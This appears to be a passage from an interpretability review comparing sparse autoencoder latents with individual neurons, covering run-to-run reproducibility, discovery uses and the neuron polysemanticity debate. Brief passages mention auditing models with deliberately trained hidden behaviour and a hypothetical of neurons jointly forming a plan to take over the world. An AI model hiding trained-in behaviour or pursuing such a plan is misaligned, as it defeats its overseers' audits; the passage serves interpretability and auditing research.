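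Two runs can learn different latents when several sets of directions describe the same region equally well. In a four-dimensional space, one run might use the four axes, and another might use four other perpendicular directions, such as (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). No latent from one run would have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any latent from the other, but both sets would cover the same space. The question of which run found the real features may then have no answer, because the model may represent the region as a whole rather than as four separate items.

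Ghosh and colleagues' study, from October 2026, varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. They paired up the latents twice, once by the directions that activate them and once by the directions they add to the reconstruction. A latent had a counterpart if both pairings agreed, and it counted as shared if both similarities were also above 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

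| Type of SAE | Training tokens | Latents with a counterpart | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

A latent's counterpart may be very different from it. In one weakly aligned pair, one latent's description concerned the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while the other's concerned mathematical formatting and code. In a strongly aligned pair, both descriptions concerned comparative adjectives followed by words such as "than".

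Yet the SAEs trained on less data scored nearly as well as the large one on several standard tests, including reconstruction and single-latent probing. Two SAEs can therefore get almost the same scores on these tests even if they share only 2% of their latents.

The percentages are harder to interpret. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). This is very unlikely to be a coincidence among thousands of latents, so the SAEs probably started from the same random values. If so, SAEs with independent starts would agree less. On the other hand, Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once, but these can't both be true with a fixed batch size. If the SAEs with less data also trained for fewer steps, the low agreement may partly reflect unfinished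 training. Two full-size runs from different starts would show how much agreement to expect at best.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on less data converge to the same dictionary as the full-data SAE as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes, among other things, that the training objective has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. Gerasimov and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this assumption for the less stable latents.

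Agreement between runs is a reasonable minimum requirement, since a latent that appears in only one run is weak evidence of anything in the model. But the same error can appear in every run. The training objective encourages absorption each time, so a "starts with S" latent with gaps could still be perfectly reproducible.

### Using latents to find candidates

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at discovering concepts that a researcher couldn't have specified in advance, and less useful for acting on concepts the researcher already knows. Using SAEs for discovery requires less certainty about what the latents are.

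Two large evaluations compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with other methods. In the first, which covered 113 classification tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE latents did not beat classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. In the second, which covered 500 concepts, several simple methods detected the concepts better than SAEs did. Prompting the model or training it further also worked better than SAE latents for making it write about a chosen concept.

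As an example of discovery, Peng and colleagues cite a study that used SAE latents to find concepts that predict how many people click on a news headline. Researchers need the latent only to find a candidate concept, such as surprise. They can then label new headlines for surprise without using the SAE and check whether the surprising ones get more clicks. The click counts are external evidence, so it doesn't matter whether "surprise" was a true feature of the language model or whether the latent missed some surprising headlines.

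Their other example is harder to confirm. Researchers have used SAE-like methods to study which concepts a language model represents after it writes the first line of a poem. This claim is about the model itself, and it has no equivalent of the click counts to check it against. Interventions can test whether a proposed concept affects the next line, but they don't show whether the model represents that concept or something that overlaps with it. Whether a claim is about the world or about the model therefore matters more for checking it than Peng and colleagues' distinction between known and unknown concepts.

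### Judging units by their use

When there is no reference to check a unit against, another option is to test whether the unit helps with a practical task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) do this with individual neurons. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

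They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models. This tests them against a known answer in a working language model, and it is more realistic than a test on artificial sums because the model learned everything else in the usual way.

Such tests bring back an external standard, but it measures how well a unit serves a task, not whether the unit is a feature of the model. A keyword search is useful for finding harmful text, for example, though a keyword isn't a feature of the model. If neurons and SAE latents were equally good at steering, that would be a reason to choose the method that needs less compute, but it wouldn't show which of them the model computes with. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a good detector, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to be sure that no harmful behaviour has been missed, since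 a useful unit can still have gaps like the one at "short".

### Neurons or latents?

In 2023, Anthropic argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, which was a main reason for turning to SAEs. Cammarata's essay argues the opposite. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so the positive and negative values of a neuron count separately.)

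Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts detecting related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final list of examples might seem arbitrary to someone who hadn't watched each step lead to the next during training. The training history is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's description of the finished neuron.

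In 2023, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. As thezvi points out, that figure can't be compared directly with the later 90%, because the models and the methods both changed. For a fairer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL. Much of the improvement therefore comes from better tools or a different standard, and without a reference one can't tell how much each contributed.

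Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard partly explains the result. According to IBTimes UK, he objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one thing, for example whether similar idioms in two languages are one concept, but thinks the exact number matters little compared with why things share a neuron.

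Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, make a similar concession and try to avoid having to define a concept. They group a neuron's activations by the other parts of the network involved, then count the groups. Most neurons had either a single group or one that clearly dominated. They mention a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes. That is two concepts by topic but could be one by spelling, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". Counting groups still requires deciding how similar two activations must be to belong to the same group, and nobody has an independent answer to that either.

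Shone and Dunlap count in yet another way, by looking at what a neuron adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Their "John" neuron shows how much this choice of method matters. It mixes password cracking with the Bible when judged by its inputs but has a single meaning when judged by its output, and both descriptions are accurate. Even a neuron that never contributes two unrelated concepts at once may have more than one meaning, because it could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another.

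Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still starts from the older view, describing each neuron as contributing to several features in a way that depends on the context. This is compatible with much of what Shone and Dunlap measured, since a neuron could contribute one concept at a time but several over a whole corpus. The two sides may disagree less about what neurons do than about whether to call it one feature or many.

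Some parts of the dispute, such as how many neurons a model uses at once, need no reference. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same increase in loss in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token. Someone who wants to interpret every neuron behind a prediction therefore has more neurons to read in a larger model, however clear each one is.

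Neurons with clear meanings wouldn't guarantee a complete explanation either. In the Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Neither neuron's description would suggest such a plan.

Cohen and colleagues could compare neurons with latents on functional groups because they could test both against the same labels, which came from a SMARTS pattern. Researchers could do the same in ordinary language models for first letters, grammatical number and ranges of numbers. If neurons failed on fewer words like "short" than latents did, that would be a real advantage for neurons. It would not settle the comparison for concepts such as the satisfaction of a good bargain, which have no independent labels for testing both.
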